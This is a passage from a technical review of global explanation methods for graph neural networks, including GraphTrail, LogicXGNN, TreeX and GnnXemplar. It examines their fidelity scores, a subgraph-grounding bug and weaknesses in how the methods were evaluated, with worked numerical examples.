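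A fairly easy experiment could check this. The original local explanations are public, so one could run GLGExplainer on them with the original GNN, then replace only the local explanations, and then only the GNN. Neither group reports doing this. Without that test, 0.96 and 0.81 are best read as what GLGExplainer can achieve when someone has carefully fitted PGExplainer to one model. For a new model, a more realistic figure is a concept-space fidelity of around 0.6, and less once the concepts are turned into pictures.

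## GraphTrail and LogicXGNN: rules built without a local explainer

If PGExplainer caused most of GLGExplainer's poor scores in the re-runs, a method without a local explainer should do better. GraphTrail and LogicXGNN, developed by the two groups that did those re-runs, take their concepts directly from the neighbourhoods that a GNN processes. Like GLGExplainer, both produce a Boolean rule over subgraphs. Because they don't use local explanations, any fault they share with GLGExplainer must come from something else.

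### Computation trees as concepts

GraphTrail's concepts are computation trees. For a GNN with $L$ layers, a node's computation tree contains every path of up to $L$ edges that starts at the node, including paths that double back. Paths that begin with the same steps share a branch until they diverge. In the nitro group from the opening example, an oxygen's tree for two layers has the oxygen at the root and the nitrogen below it. Below the nitrogen are the carbon and both oxygens, because a path may return to its starting point.

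Armgaan and colleagues justify using these trees with two lemmas. The first is that a node's tree contains everything needed to compute its vector, since messages travel only one edge per layer. The second is that two nodes with identical trees get identical vectors. The second lemma follows from a known result that no message-passing GNN can distinguish graphs that the Weisfeiler–Lehman test, a standard procedure for comparing graphs, cannot. The two oxygens in the nitro group have the same tree, so both have the vector (1, 2, 3).

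The usual pooling methods ignore where nodes are in the graph when combining their vectors, so the classifier's output depends only on which trees the graph contains and how many times each occurs. The four atoms in the example have three distinct trees, one for the carbon, one for the nitrogen and one shared by the two oxygens, so GraphTrail represents the fragment with the concept vector (1, 1, 2). GLGExplainer's concept vector only records whether each concept is present, not how often it occurs.

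The trees also make the search manageable. An average Mutagenicity molecule has about two billion possible sets of edges, but the whole dataset has only about 131,000 atoms, so it has at most that many distinct trees. Checking whether two trees are identical takes time proportional to their size, while the same check for general subgraphs can take exponential time.

GraphTrail can't choose a motif smaller than a full neighbourhood. All the GNNs that Armgaan and colleagues trained had three layers, so each tree covers everything within three bonds of an atom. The tree for a nitro group's nitrogen therefore depends on whether the ring next to it carries a chlorine nearby. GLGExplainer's embedder could in principle group such variants, but GraphTrail has no grouping step, so its formula must list them separately or leave some out.

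### Ranking the trees with Shapley values

To find the trees that matter, GraphTrail borrows the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a team's winnings among its players according to their average contribution. Here the players are the $m$ distinct trees in the dataset. The value of a set $S$ of trees measures how well the GNN classifies all the graphs when it pools only the nodes whose trees are in $S$:

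$$V(S) = \sum_{G} \log \Phi(G^S)_{y_G}$$

where $\Phi(G^S)_{y_G}$ is the probability that the GNN then gives to the graph's true class $y_G$. The Shapley value of tree $i$ is its average effect on $V$ over all the sets it could join:

$$\psi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\bigl(V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S)\bigr)$$

Suppose there are 100 molecules and only two trees, one around a nitro nitrogen ($N$) and one around a ring carbon ($R$). With no trees, the GNN gives both classes a probability of 0.5, so $V = 100 \ln 0.5 \approx -69$. The other values are invented:

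| Trees pooled | $V$ |
|---|---|
| None | −69 |
| $N$ | −40 |
| $R$ | −60 |
| $N$ and $R$ | −35 |

$N$ adds 29 if it joins first and 25 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, 27. $R$ adds 9 or 5, so its Shapley value is 7, and GraphTrail would rank $N$ first.

With thousands of trees there are too many sets to try, so GraphTrail samples some of them and estimates the values by weighted linear regression. It computes each tree's vector once and stores it. For sum pooling, it then gets the graph's vector under $S$ by multiplying the stored vectors by their counts and adding them up, without repeating message passing. A faster variant, GraphTrail-S, computes the ranking on a subset of the training graphs that keeps the class proportions.

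$V$ compares the GNN's output with the true labels, which is an odd choice for a method that explains a model. A tree that pushes the GNN toward wrong answers lowers $V$ and gets a low or negative score, however much the GNN relies on it. Suppose a tree around a chlorine atom lowers the GNN's probability for the right class from 0.8 to 0.3 on ten harmless molecules. Including it lowers $V$ by $10 \ln(0.8/0.3) \approx 9.8$, so the tree will probably rank too low to be used in the formula. Replacing $y_G$ with the GNN's own answer would avoid this. Pooling only some of the nodes also produces vectors unlike those the final stage was trained on, and deleting part of a molecule causes the same problem.

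### From ranked trees to a formula

GraphTrail keeps the $k$ highest-ranked trees and looks for a formula that combines them with "and", "or", "not" and "exclusive or". The technique is symbolic regression, a search over expressions instead of over numerical weights. Each candidate formula $f$ gets the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(f) = \text{disagreements with the GNN} + \alpha \cdot \text{number of operators and variables}$$

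Suppose the formula $N$ differs from the GNN's predictions on 20 molecules and $N \lor R$ differs on 18. With $\alpha = 2$, their losses are 20 + 2 × 1 = 22 and 18 + 2 × 3 = 24, so the shorter formula has the lower loss. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the losses are 20.5 and 19.5, so the longer formula does. This step fits the formula to the GNN's predictions, whereas the ranking does not use them for fitting.

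The search is evolutionary and starts with several populations of short random formulas. In repeated tournaments, the algorithm copies the formula with the lowest loss and either mutates the copy, for example by swapping an operator, or exchanges parts between two good formulas. The offspring replace the oldest members. The algorithm keeps the best formula of each length and finally returns the one with the lowest loss. Armgaan and colleagues raise $k$ until fidelity stops improving, at around 50 trees on most datasets.

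The resulting fidelity, averaged over three seeds, is concept-space fidelity, because Armgaan and colleagues compute it on the trees themselves:

| Dataset | GraphTrail | GraphTrail-S | Formula over randomly chosen trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| MUTAG | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| NCI1 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

The ranking is useful even though it uses labels, because with random trees the formula performs close to chance on three of the four datasets.

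On the same GNNs, GraphTrail beats GLGExplainer by 39 points on BAMultiShapes and 10 on Mutagenicity. The difference can't be attributed to the local explainer alone, because GraphTrail also drops the embedder and the prototypes. GraphTrail's remaining error is easier to interpret, because no local explainer is involved. On Mutagenicity its formula disagrees with the GNN on 28 per cent of the molecules, and adding more trees barely helps. One likely cause, according to Armgaan and colleagues, is that neither method's formulas can express how often a concept occurs. The default GNN adds up its node vectors, so three nitro groups can affect its output more than one does, but a formula that only records whether a nitro group is present can't capture this.

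GraphTrail's formulas do seem to reproduce the GNN's mistakes. On test graphs, their accuracy against the true labels is 0.83 for BAMultiShapes and 0.65 for Mutagenicity, both lower than their fidelity. By the calculation used for GLGExplainer, they repeat roughly 83 per cent of the GNN's errors on BAMultiShapes, where it makes only about a dozen, and 65 per cent on Mutagenicity.

### GraphTrail's invalid subgraphs

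A tree with repeated atoms means little to a chemist, so GraphTrail replaces each tree in the formula with a subgraph, namely the neighbourhood that most often produces that tree. This grounding step should be safe, because every such neighbourhood comes from a real graph. In practice it went badly wrong when Geng and colleagues tested it:

| Dataset | Concept-space fidelity (%) | Data-grounded fidelity (%) |
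|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 84.7 | 79.8 |
| BBBP | 97.2 | 50.0 |
| Mutagenicity | 73.9 | 65.9 |
| NCI1 | 68.7 | 60.0 |
| IMDB | 66.7 | 35.4 |

GraphTrail's replicated concept-space scores are within about three points of the original ones on the three datasets that both groups used, so this part of GraphTrail replicates well, unlike the same part of GLGExplainer.

Geng and colleagues traced the invalid subgraphs to one function in GraphTrail's code. The program keeps two copies of each tree, one with the atom types and one with only identification numbers. The function merges them by position, matching the first atom listed in one copy with the first in the other. This assumes that both copies list the atoms in the same order, which they may not. An atom type can therefore end up in the wrong place, such as hydrogen in a ring, although hydrogen forms only one bond. A comment in the original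 code already marks the assumption as incorrect.

On BBBP, none of the subgraphs that GraphTrail returned occurred in any molecule. Every concept in the formula is therefore false for every molecule, so the formula always gives the same answer. It is right on all the molecules the GNN puts in that class and wrong on all the others, so its accuracy averaged over the two classes is exactly 50 per cent. The trees had predicted 97 per cent of the GNN's answers, but a bookkeeping error in drawing them lost all of that information.

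Geng and colleagues contradict themselves about GraphTrail's subgraphs for Mutagenicity. They state in the introduction that none is chemically valid or matches a molecule, but in the results they report a valid share of 61.9 per cent over three seeds. The introduction may describe a single run.

The bug also casts doubt on GraphTrail's best qualitative result. Armgaan and colleagues found six of the eight general toxicophores in their Mutagenicity formula, though two appear only as possible extensions of the structures drawn. According to Geng and colleagues, the GraphTrail team confirmed that invalid subgraphs can occur and that it had redrawn the published ones by hand. Some of the resemblance to known toxicophores may therefore come from the redrawing.

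Fixing the function would not solve everything, because fidelity also fell by 31 points on IMDB, whose nodes have no features to misplace. That left it well below the 50 per cent that always giving the same answer would score. One reason may be that a graph can contain a subgraph without containing the corresponding computation tree. In a one-layer GNN, the tree of a nitro oxygen requires an oxygen whose only neighbour is a nitrogen. The corresponding subgraph is a nitrogen–oxygen bond, and the test only checks whether a molecule contains one, so it also accepts an oxygen between a nitrogen and a carbon, which has a different tree. This mismatch could be severe in networks as dense as IMDB's. Armgaan and colleagues themselves note that different subgraphs can also have the same computation trees. Both problems affect any method that presents a GNN's computation as a list of subgraphs.

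### LogicXGNN's predicates

LogicXGNN tries to keep the link to real subgraphs from the start. Each of its concepts is a predicate, a statement that is true or false of a node, and has two parts. One part is the shape of the node's neighbourhood, which LogicXGNN encodes as a Weisfeiler–Lehman hash, a short code made by repeatedly combining each node's label with its neighbours' labels. The hash leaves out atom types, so neighbourhoods with the same shape get the same code even if their atoms differ.

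The other part of the predicate records how the GNN represents that neighbourhood. LogicXGNN fits a decision tree that predicts the GNN's answers from the pooled graph vectors, and takes from it the vector positions the tree uses and their thresholds. It then applies the same thresholds to each node's own vector, writing 1 where the value reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise. Two nodes satisfy the same predicate if they have the same hash and the same 0s and 1s. A graph satisfies a predicate if at least one of its nodes does.

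Geng and colleagues illustrate the method with five small graphs and a one-layer GNN that classifies all of them correctly. Nodes are of type A or B, and a leaf is a node with a single neighbour:

| Graph | Shape | Pooled value | GNN's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A node with three leaves | 0.125 | class 0 |
| 2 | A node with four leaves | 0.120 | class 0 |
| 3 | Two joined nodes with two leaves each | 0.117 | class 0 |
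| 4 | A triangle with one leaf | 0.295 | class 1 |
| 5 | A triangle with two leaves on the same corner | 0.272 | class 1 |

The pooled value is the mean of one number in the node vectors, and a threshold of 0.18 separates the classes. In the first graph, for instance, three nodes have the value 0.1 and a leaf of type B has 0.2. Applying the threshold to every node of the five graphs gives six predicates:

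| Predicate | Number of neighbours | Node's own value |
|---|---|---|
| $p_1$ | one | below 0.18 |
| $p_2$ | one | at least 0.18 |
| $p_3$ | two | at least 0.18 |
| $p_4$ | three | below 0.18 |
| $p_5$ | four | at least 0.18 |
| $p_6$ | four | below 0.18 |

Each graph becomes a row of six truth values. The first satisfies $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_4$ only, which as a clause reads $p_1 \land p_2 \land \lnot p_3 \land p_4 \land \lnot p_5 \land \lnot p_6$. LogicXGNN gives these rows to a second decision tree, which finds that one predicate is enough:

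$$\lnot p_3 \Rightarrow \text{class 0}, \qquad p_3 \Rightarrow \text{class 1}$$

Since $p_3$ is the only predicate for nodes with two neighbours, the final rule is that a graph belongs to class 1 if some node has exactly two neighbours.

The rule "class 1 if the graph contains a triangle" would fit the five graphs equally well, so fidelity on those graphs can't rule it out. But it can't describe this GNN, which has one layer and no features beyond type and number of neighbours, and so can't detect whether two of a node's neighbours are connected. Building predicates from what the layers can compute excludes such an explanation.

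The rule in this example can disagree with the GNN. Suppose a nine-node graph has a middle node connected to two others, each of which has three leaves. If the middle node has the value 0.5, like one of the triangle nodes, and the other eight have 0.1, the mean is 0.144 and the GNN predicts class 0. The rule gives class 1 because the middle node has two neighbours. The GNN's prediction depends on the share of such nodes in the graph, while the rule depends only on whether there is one. LogicXGNN therefore has the same limitation as GraphTrail, and neither uses a local explainer.

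### Grounding by learned rules

A predicate that contains the GNN's internal values is no use to a reader, so LogicXGNN translates it into conditions on the input. To distinguish $p_1$ from $p_2$, which has the same shape, it trains a small decision tree on the features of the nodes involved. In the resulting conditions, $p_1$ applies to leaves of type A in the input graph and $p_2$ to leaves of type B.

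For larger neighbourhoods, LogicXGNN first has to align the nodes of different subgraphs. It sorts them into orbits, which are groups of nodes that can be swapped without changing the subgraph's shape. In the first example graph, the three leaves form one orbit and the centre forms another. It then puts the orbits in a fixed order, counts the atom types in each and trains the decision tree on the counts. This solves the alignment problem that kept GLocalX's column-by-column operations from working on graphs, but only for subgraphs of identical shape.

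On BBBP, for example, one predicate holds if a particular orbit has exactly one oxygen and certain edges include at least one carbon–oxygen bond, or if the orbit has no oxygen and those edges include at least two carbon–oxygen bonds and no carbon–nitrogen bond. The reader also sees the five real subgraphs that most often satisfy the predicate. This kind of rule is more general than a single picture but harder to understand, and a class rule contains several of these rules.

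The number of predicates can be very large. The printed rules for BAMultiShapes include a predicate numbered 4,495. The training set has 800 graphs of about 40 nodes each, or about 32,000 nodes in total, so the average predicate covers at most about seven nodes. In the random part of these graphs, almost every neighbourhood has its own shape.

Geng and colleagues nevertheless report that LogicXGNN recovers the logic of BAMultiShapes. At a tree depth of five, they identify the clause $p_{52} \land p_{55}$ with "house and wheel" and $p_{280} \land p_{113}$ with "wheel and grid", and they say that the complete rule appears at depth ten. The printed formula for class 1 undermines the second identification, because it contains the clause with both $p_{113}$ and $\lnot p_{113}$, which makes $p_{113}$ irrelevant. Decision trees often produce such pairs because they may split a branch to separate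 the classes slightly better even when both sides have the same majority class. The target rule is also wrong for the dataset, because it puts every graph with at least two motifs in class 1, whereas graphs with all three belong to class 0.

### Is the comparison fair?

LogicXGNN has a data-grounded fidelity of 82.7 per cent on BAMultiShapes, 85.3 on BBBP, 81.4 on Mutagenicity, 73.8 on NCI1 and 74.2 on IMDB. Its lead over GraphTrail ranges from 3 points on BAMultiShapes to 39 on IMDB. It is also much faster, taking about 10 minutes on Mutagenicity compared with five and a half hours for GraphTrail.

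Some of LogicXGNN's lead probably comes from looser matching. Its predicates can match by a learned rule, while GraphTrail's concepts, like GLGExplainer's, match only the exact subgraph shown. Testing the learned rule is fair because it is part of the explanation the reader gets, but we can't tell from the scores whether LogicXGNN found better concepts or only matched them more loosely. Geng and colleagues don't report testing LogicXGNN with its pictures alone or giving GraphTrail's trees learned rules, either of which would answer this.

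The LogicXGNN paper also gives no concept-space fidelity for its own method, so the loss from its grounding is unknown. The paper is ambiguous about what the test measures. Its appendix describes matching by subgraph or learned rule, but the main text refers to the original definition of a predicate, which requires the GNN's internal values. Under that definition, the score would be closer to concept-space fidelity.

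Geng and colleagues also used the best tree depth for LogicXGNN but ran GraphTrail and GLGExplainer with default settings. If they chose the depth by its test score, the result is too optimistic. This matters most on BAMultiShapes, where a fidelity of 83 per cent on 200 test graphs has a standard error of about 2.7 points, nearly as large as the lead.

The fidelity figures for BBBP are inconsistent. LogicXGNN's rules are right on 47.9 per cent of class 0 and 98.2 per cent of class 1. If both classes had equal weight, as GraphTrail's score of exactly 50.0 suggests, LogicXGNN's fidelity would be 73.0 per cent. The published 85.3 is what you would get by counting matches across all molecules if about three-quarters of them were in class 1. In that case, always answering "class 1" would match the GNN about 75 per cent of the time. LogicXGNN still scores higher than GraphTrail on BBBP, but by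 about 23 points instead of 35 if both methods use equal weights. Its rules also miss more than half of class 0, the molecules that can't cross into the brain.

The best evidence for LogicXGNN comes from Mutagenicity, where its grounded rules match the GNN on 81.4 per cent of the molecules. GraphTrail's trees match it on only 73.9 per cent, even in concept space, before they are grounded. On BBBP and BAMultiShapes, GraphTrail's trees do better in concept space than LogicXGNN's grounded rules. GraphTrail's trees are thus not generally worse concepts, and much of its deficit arises when it turns them into pictures.

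Only LogicXGNN produced results on the very large datasets, because the two older methods ran out of time. It reached 87.4 per cent on 203,088 Reddit discussion threads but only 59.7 per cent on 127,094 networks of Twitch users. The three individual runs listed for Twitch average 56.8 per cent, which suggests an error in one of the tables.

### Rules that are more accurate than the model

Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Interpretable Logic Rules from Graph Neural Networks*, described an earlier version of LogicXGNN and presented it partly as a classifier in its own right. They compared its accuracy with that of the GNNs it explained:

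| Dataset | GNN's accuracy (%) | Rules' accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 81.0 | 91.0 |
| BBBP | 83.3 | 85.1 |
| Mutagenicity | 74.8 | 76.4 |
| NCI1 | 75.2 | 74.7 |
| IMDB | 71.8 | 65.7 |
| AIDS | 81.2 | 94.3 |

The AIDS dataset contains 2,000 molecules labelled by their activity against HIV. Geng and colleagues see the rules' ability to outperform the GNN as a strength, and suggest that the rules might replace it.

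Being more accurate than the GNN is a bad sign for an explanation, because a description of the GNN should reproduce its errors. On BAMultiShapes the GNN gets 19 graphs in 100 wrong and the rules get 9 wrong, so the rules must correct at least 10 of the GNN's errors. They therefore match the GNN on at most 90 graphs in 100 and repeat fewer than half of its errors. On AIDS they repeat less than a third. The rules must contain a good deal of information from the data that the GNN had not learned.

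This could happen because of how LogicXGNN fits its rules. The 2025 version fitted its decision trees to what the paper calls the label vector, and it built the final rules only from training graphs that the GNN had classified correctly. The 2026 version fits the trees to the GNN's predictions but still excludes misclassified graphs when building the final rules. Labels and predictions are identical on the remaining graphs, so the data for the final tree contain no case that would distinguish explaining the model from learning the task. If a GNN misclassifies every graph with three motifs, as the one studied by Azzolin and colleagues did, LogicXGNN has no such graph to learn from at this stage.

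The newer version appears to follow the GNN more closely. On Mutagenicity, its rules have a fidelity of 81.4 per cent and an accuracy of 68.7 per cent, while the GNN's accuracy is 78.7 per cent. If these figures are not class-weighted, the rules repeat about four-fifths of the GNN's errors. The predicates still contain the GNN's internal values, which may be how its mistakes get into the rules. The same estimate is not possible for BAMultiShapes and IMDB because the paper lists identical accuracy and fidelity figures for them, including the standard deviations, and one set is probably a copying error.

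For the same reason, agreement with chemistry is weak evidence that the rules describe the model. The 2025 version found the nitro group on aromatic rings and the trichloromethyl group, both known warning signs for mutagenicity, but a rule learner trained on the labels alone could have found them too.

### Perfect fidelity to a model that has learned nothing

LogicXGNN's fidelity is highest on models that hardly work. Geng and colleagues trained two further types of GNN on BAMultiShapes, a GAT and a GraphSAGE. Both had an accuracy of 47.5 per cent, and LogicXGNN's fidelity to each was 100 per cent. In GraphTrail's experiments, fidelity was also 1.00 for a GAT with an accuracy of 0.50, and Armgaan and colleagues print this in bold as the best result in its row.

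Neither paper reports whether these GNNs assign every graph to the same class, but the accuracy figures suggest that they do. With a test set of 200 graphs, 47.5 per cent is 95 correct answers. A GNN that always chose the same class would score exactly that if 95 of the graphs belonged to that class. Two different architectures would be unlikely to reach the same accuracy in any other way.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect GAT and GraphSAGE to fail. A GAT takes a weighted average of the neighbours' vectors, with weights that add up to 1, and GraphSAGE in its common form takes a plain average. If all nodes start with the same features, as is usual in synthetic data where only the shape matters, averaging leaves every node in every graph with the same vector. Mean pooling doesn't change that vector, so the GNN must give every graph the same class. A GIN adds up the neighbours'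 vectors and a GCN weights them by the number of connections, so both can tell nodes apart, and both reached 80.5 per cent. Geng and colleagues attribute the failure of the other two to "limited expressive power".

For such a GNN, all the correctly classified graphs belong to one class, so LogicXGNN's final decision tree has nothing to split. The resulting rule uses no predicates and assigns every graph to that class. This always matches the GNN's prediction, so LogicXGNN's score follows automatically.

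One result seems to contradict this reading. A fixed answer is easy to imitate, yet the better of the two older methods reached only 73.7 per cent on the GraphSAGE and 83.0 per cent on the GAT. Grounding may be the cause here too. GraphTrail's search might return a formula containing a very common tree, which is true of nearly every graph, and replacing the tree with a subgraph could make the formula false for some of them. The older methods would then lose points because their formulas include a concept when the model uses none.

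A table of how many graphs each GNN assigned to each class would settle the question. Geng and colleagues cite the scores across architectures as evidence that LogicXGNN works with any type of GNN, but the two perfect scores probably don't support that claim. LogicXGNN's other fidelity scores across datasets and architectures range from 68 to 85 per cent.

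## TreeX, GnnXemplar and GRAFT: other ways to summarise many instances

Three other methods from 2025 and 2026 also explain a class by summarising many instances, but none produces a Boolean formula over subgraphs. TreeX explains GNNs that classify whole graphs, while GnnXemplar and GRAFT explain GNNs that classify single nodes in one large network, such as the papers in a citation network.

| Method | What the GNN classifies | What the method summarises | What the reader gets |
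|---|---|---|---|
| TreeX | whole graphs | computation trees | subgraphs with a weight for each class |
| GnnXemplar | nodes | neighbourhoods of representative nodes | a rule in plain English |
| GRAFT | nodes | feature attributions of ten nodes per class | a ranked list of input features |

Good results on nodes may not carry over to molecules. Linked nodes often belong to the same class, which gives a rule an easy cue that separate molecules don't offer. A node classifier also has no pooling step, so a method that explains it doesn't have to account for how many times a motif occurs in a graph.

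### TreeX: trimming and clustering computation trees

In *TreeX*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) represent each node's computation tree by the node's last-layer vector, as GraphTrail does. They prove that this is exact for GNNs such as GIN, where two nodes get the same vector only if their trees are identical. One run of the GNN therefore gives a vector for every tree in a graph.

TreeX first groups the trees within each graph. It uses k-means, an algorithm that assigns each vector to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats. For each cluster, TreeX counts how many trees contain each edge and keeps the edges with the highest count. Suppose a two-layer GNN processes a ring with a nitro group, and one cluster contains the nitrogen and both oxygens:

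| Bond | Nitrogen's tree | Each oxygen's tree | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen to either oxygen | yes | yes | 3 |
| Nitrogen to ring carbon | yes | yes | 3 |
| Ring carbon to either ring neighbour | yes | no | 1 |

The subgraph that remains is the nitro group with its bond to the ring. GraphTrail would have to keep the whole neighbourhood.

TreeX then runs k-means again on the subgraphs from all graphs, representing each by the centre of its cluster. This gives up to 30 concepts on most datasets. TreeX illustrates each concept with the subgraph closest to the concept's centre and merges concepts that would have the same illustration.

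The last step links concepts to classes. Let $K_{ij}$ be the number of trees in graph $i$ that belong to concept $j$, and $m_j$ the concept's vector. For each class $t$, TreeX learns one weight $w_{tj}$ per concept and passes the weighted sum to the GNN's own final stage $\Psi$:

$$\hat{y}_i = \Psi\Bigl(\sum_j w_{tj}\, K_{ij}\, m_j\Bigr)$$

Training raises the probability of class $t$ and penalises large weights. Because the sum includes counts, TreeX can express that a molecule has three nitro groups, which the earlier methods' Boolean formulas cannot do.

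The clustering needs similar vectors to mean similar subgraphs. Lu and colleagues assume this, and the proof about identical trees does not establish it. Two nearby vectors have similar effects on the pooled vector, but the subgraphs behind them could still look quite different.

The resulting concepts are easy to recognise. On BA-2Motifs, a synthetic dataset where every graph contains either a five-node cycle or a house, TreeX found both motifs and assigned them to the right classes. On Mutagenicity, it linked the nitro and amine groups to the mutagenic class. Lu and colleagues also ran GLGExplainer on the same GNNs. It failed to find the house on BAMultiShapes, and they don't report its fidelity.

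### Testing the class rule on single graphs

Lu and colleagues argue that a global explanation should apply to individual graphs, because otherwise its faithfulness is hard to check. This principle is sound, and TreeX also shows how much each concept in a given graph contributes. They say that GLGExplainer cannot be applied to individual graphs and leave it out of their fidelity tests. However, GLGExplainer's formula does classify individual graphs, and Azzolin and colleagues measured its fidelity that way.

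The tests used three-layer GINs with accuracies of 0.97 on BAMultiShapes, 0.81 on Mutagenicity and 0.80 on NCI1. For comparison, Lu and colleagues ran local explainers, including EiG-Search, an earlier method by some of the same researchers. The scores show how often the GNN's prediction stayed the same when it was based on the explanation alone:

| Dataset and class | TreeX | EiG-Search | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer |
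|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes, class 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| BAMultiShapes, class 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| Mutagenicity, class 0 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Mutagenicity, class 1 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| NCI1, class 0 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| NCI1, class 1 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.15 |

TreeX's near-perfect scores are much weaker evidence than they look. They cover only graphs the GNN classified correctly, and for each graph the test uses the rule for the class the GNN chose. Each rule is trained only to produce its own class, so it can succeed on almost any graph.

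Suppose each concept's vector is a single number, +1 for nitro groups and −1 for rings, and the GNN predicts "mutagenic" if the average is above zero. A molecule with one nitro tree and three ring trees has an average of −0.5, so the GNN predicts "non-mutagenic". If the mutagenic rule has weights of 0.2 for nitro groups and −0.1 for rings, its sum is 0.2 × 1 + (−0.1) × (−3) = 0.5, so it returns "mutagenic". A non-mutagenic rule with the opposite weights gives −0.5 and returns "non-mutagenic", so each rule returns its own class for the same molecule.

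In their experiments, Lu and colleagues applied the rule for the true class to the graphs that the GNN had misclassified. The rule returned the true class for all such graphs on BAMultiShapes, at least 90 per cent on Mutagenicity and at least 74 per cent on NCI1. They present this as a way of finding out why the GNN was wrong, but it also means that a rule can return its class when the GNN predicts the other class. A proper test would apply both rules to every graph, without using the GNN's prediction to choose between them, and check whether the result of the more confident rule matches the GNN's prediction.

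A second score has the same problem. On Mutagenicity, the GNN's final stage gave the predicted class a probability 21 to 25 percentage points higher for TreeX's weighted concepts than for the original molecules. Lu and colleagues treat this increase as a strength of TreeX, but an accurate description of the GNN's behaviour should reproduce its confidence, even when that confidence is low.

### What TreeX does to a rare pattern

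On BAMultiShapes, TreeX gives houses, grids and wheels positive weights for class 1 and the random background a positive weight for class 0. Adding up these weights suggests that a third motif makes class 1 more likely, but graphs with all three motifs belong to class 0. Lu and colleagues say that TreeX did not capture this exception, whereas *Model-Level GNN Explanations via Rule-to-Graph Readout for Logit Reconstruction* says that TreeX did find it, though perhaps for a different GNN.

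Lu and colleagues attribute the omission to the GNN's imperfect accuracy. But their GNN classified 99 per cent of its training graphs correctly, while the GNN of Azzolin and colleagues, which missed the exception entirely, reached only 94 per cent. The more accurate GNN may well have learned the exception, in which case TreeX left out something the GNN had learned. Measuring that GNN's accuracy on graphs with three motifs would show whether it had.

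A rare motif can also disappear during clustering. With five subgraphs per molecule, Mutagenicity yields about 21,700 subgraphs for 30 concepts, or roughly 700 per concept. Suppose 40 of them show an unusual toxic group. K-means tries to minimise the total squared distance to the cluster centres, and giving a group of size $a$ its own cluster instead of merging it with a group of size $b$ saves

$$\frac{ab}{a+b}\,d^2$$

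where $d$ is the distance between the two groups' centres. Separating the 40 from a common group of 700 saves $37.8\,d^2$. Splitting the common group into two halves of 350 saves $175\,d^2$ if their centres are equally far apart, and still saves more if they are only half as far apart. K-means will therefore often use a spare concept to divide a common pattern more finely. The 40 subgraphs then end up in a large cluster, and since the picture shows the member closest to the centre, the reader never sees the unusual group.

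### GnnXemplar: representative nodes and written rules

Two of GraphTrail's developers also worked on *GnnXemplar*, which is designed for networks where exact subgraphs rarely repeat. In a citation network, for instance, each node may have hundreds of features describing a paper's text, so hardly any two neighbourhoods are identical. *GnnXemplar*, an oral presentation at NeurIPS 2025, borrows from exemplar theory in psychology, which holds that people categorise new things by comparing them with remembered examples.

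GnnXemplar first looks for nodes that can represent many others. Node $v$ represents node $u$ if $v$ is among the five nodes closest to $u$ in the GNN's embedding space, counting only nodes with the same predicted class. The method then repeatedly picks the node that represents the most nodes not yet covered. Suppose A represents nodes 1 to 6, B represents nodes 3 to 7, and C represents nodes 8 and 9. The method picks A first and C second, because B would add only node 7. For a fixed number of picks, this procedure is guaranteed to cover at least 63 per cent as many nodes as the best possible choice. In the experiments, it stopped once it had covered 95 per cent of the nodes.

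GnnXemplar can save time on large networks by using a random sample to estimate how representative each node is. *GnnXemplar* proves that the sample size needed for a given error doesn't depend on the size of the network. About 3,000 nodes are enough to keep the error for a given node within five percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. This guarantee is of little use in practice, because a node represents only five others on average, which in a class of 5,000 nodes is 0.1 per cent, far less than the permitted error. In the experiments, however, samples of 5 to 10 per cent gave nearly the same fidelity as using every node.

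A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, then writes a rule for each representative node:

1. The program samples 50 nodes that the exemplar represents and 50 that it doesn't, and uses 60 per cent of them for writing the rule and the rest for checking it.
2. For each node, the prompt lists its features, the classes that the GNN predicts for its neighbours at each distance, and how much the features at each distance differ from the exemplar's.
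3. The language model writes a short Python function that returns true or false.
4. The program runs the function and sends back the nodes it got wrong, and the language model revises it.
5. The loop ends when the function is right on at least 95 per cent of the checking nodes, or after five rounds.

The language model also translates the function into English. A node satisfies the class rule if it satisfies at least one exemplar's rule.

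### Rules that rely on the GNN's other predictions

One published function covers "Rule Learning", one of seven topics in the citation network TAGCora. It has two parts, one per exemplar. The first gives a paper 0.5 points for containing a phrase such as "hypothesis space", 0.3 if more than 80 per cent of its direct neighbours are in the class, and 0.2 if the same is true of the papers two links away. A total of 0.5 is enough, so a paper can qualify through its wording alone or its neighbours alone. The second part uses similar phrases but lower neighbour thresholds of 70 and 50 per cent, so any paper that qualifies through its neighbours under the first part also qualifies under the second.

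The neighbours' classes in these rules are the GNN's own predictions, whereas its inputs are features and links. If the GNN gives a group of linked papers the same class because they use similar words, a rule based on the class of most neighbours will match its predictions without including any of those words. High fidelity in such a network partly reflects neighbours' tendency to get the same prediction. An obvious baseline would give each node the most common prediction among its neighbours, but none of the three methods in the comparison does this.

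*GnnXemplar* reports fidelity on test nodes along with precision, the share of nodes satisfying a rule that the GNN also puts in the class, and recall, the share of nodes in the class that satisfy the rule:

| Network | Nodes | Fidelity | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAGCora | papers | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Citeseer | papers | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| WikiCS | Wikipedia articles | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
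| ogbn-arxiv | papers | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.67 |
| Amazon-ratings | products | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Questions | users of a question site | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Minesweeper | cells of a game board | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| BA-Shapes | nodes of a synthetic graph | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The figures suggest that half the test nodes for each class were in the class and half were not. With that split, a rule on WikiCS that matched 58 per cent of the nodes in the class and almost none of those outside it would have a fidelity of about 0.78, which is the published score. A rule that matched no nodes would score 0.50.

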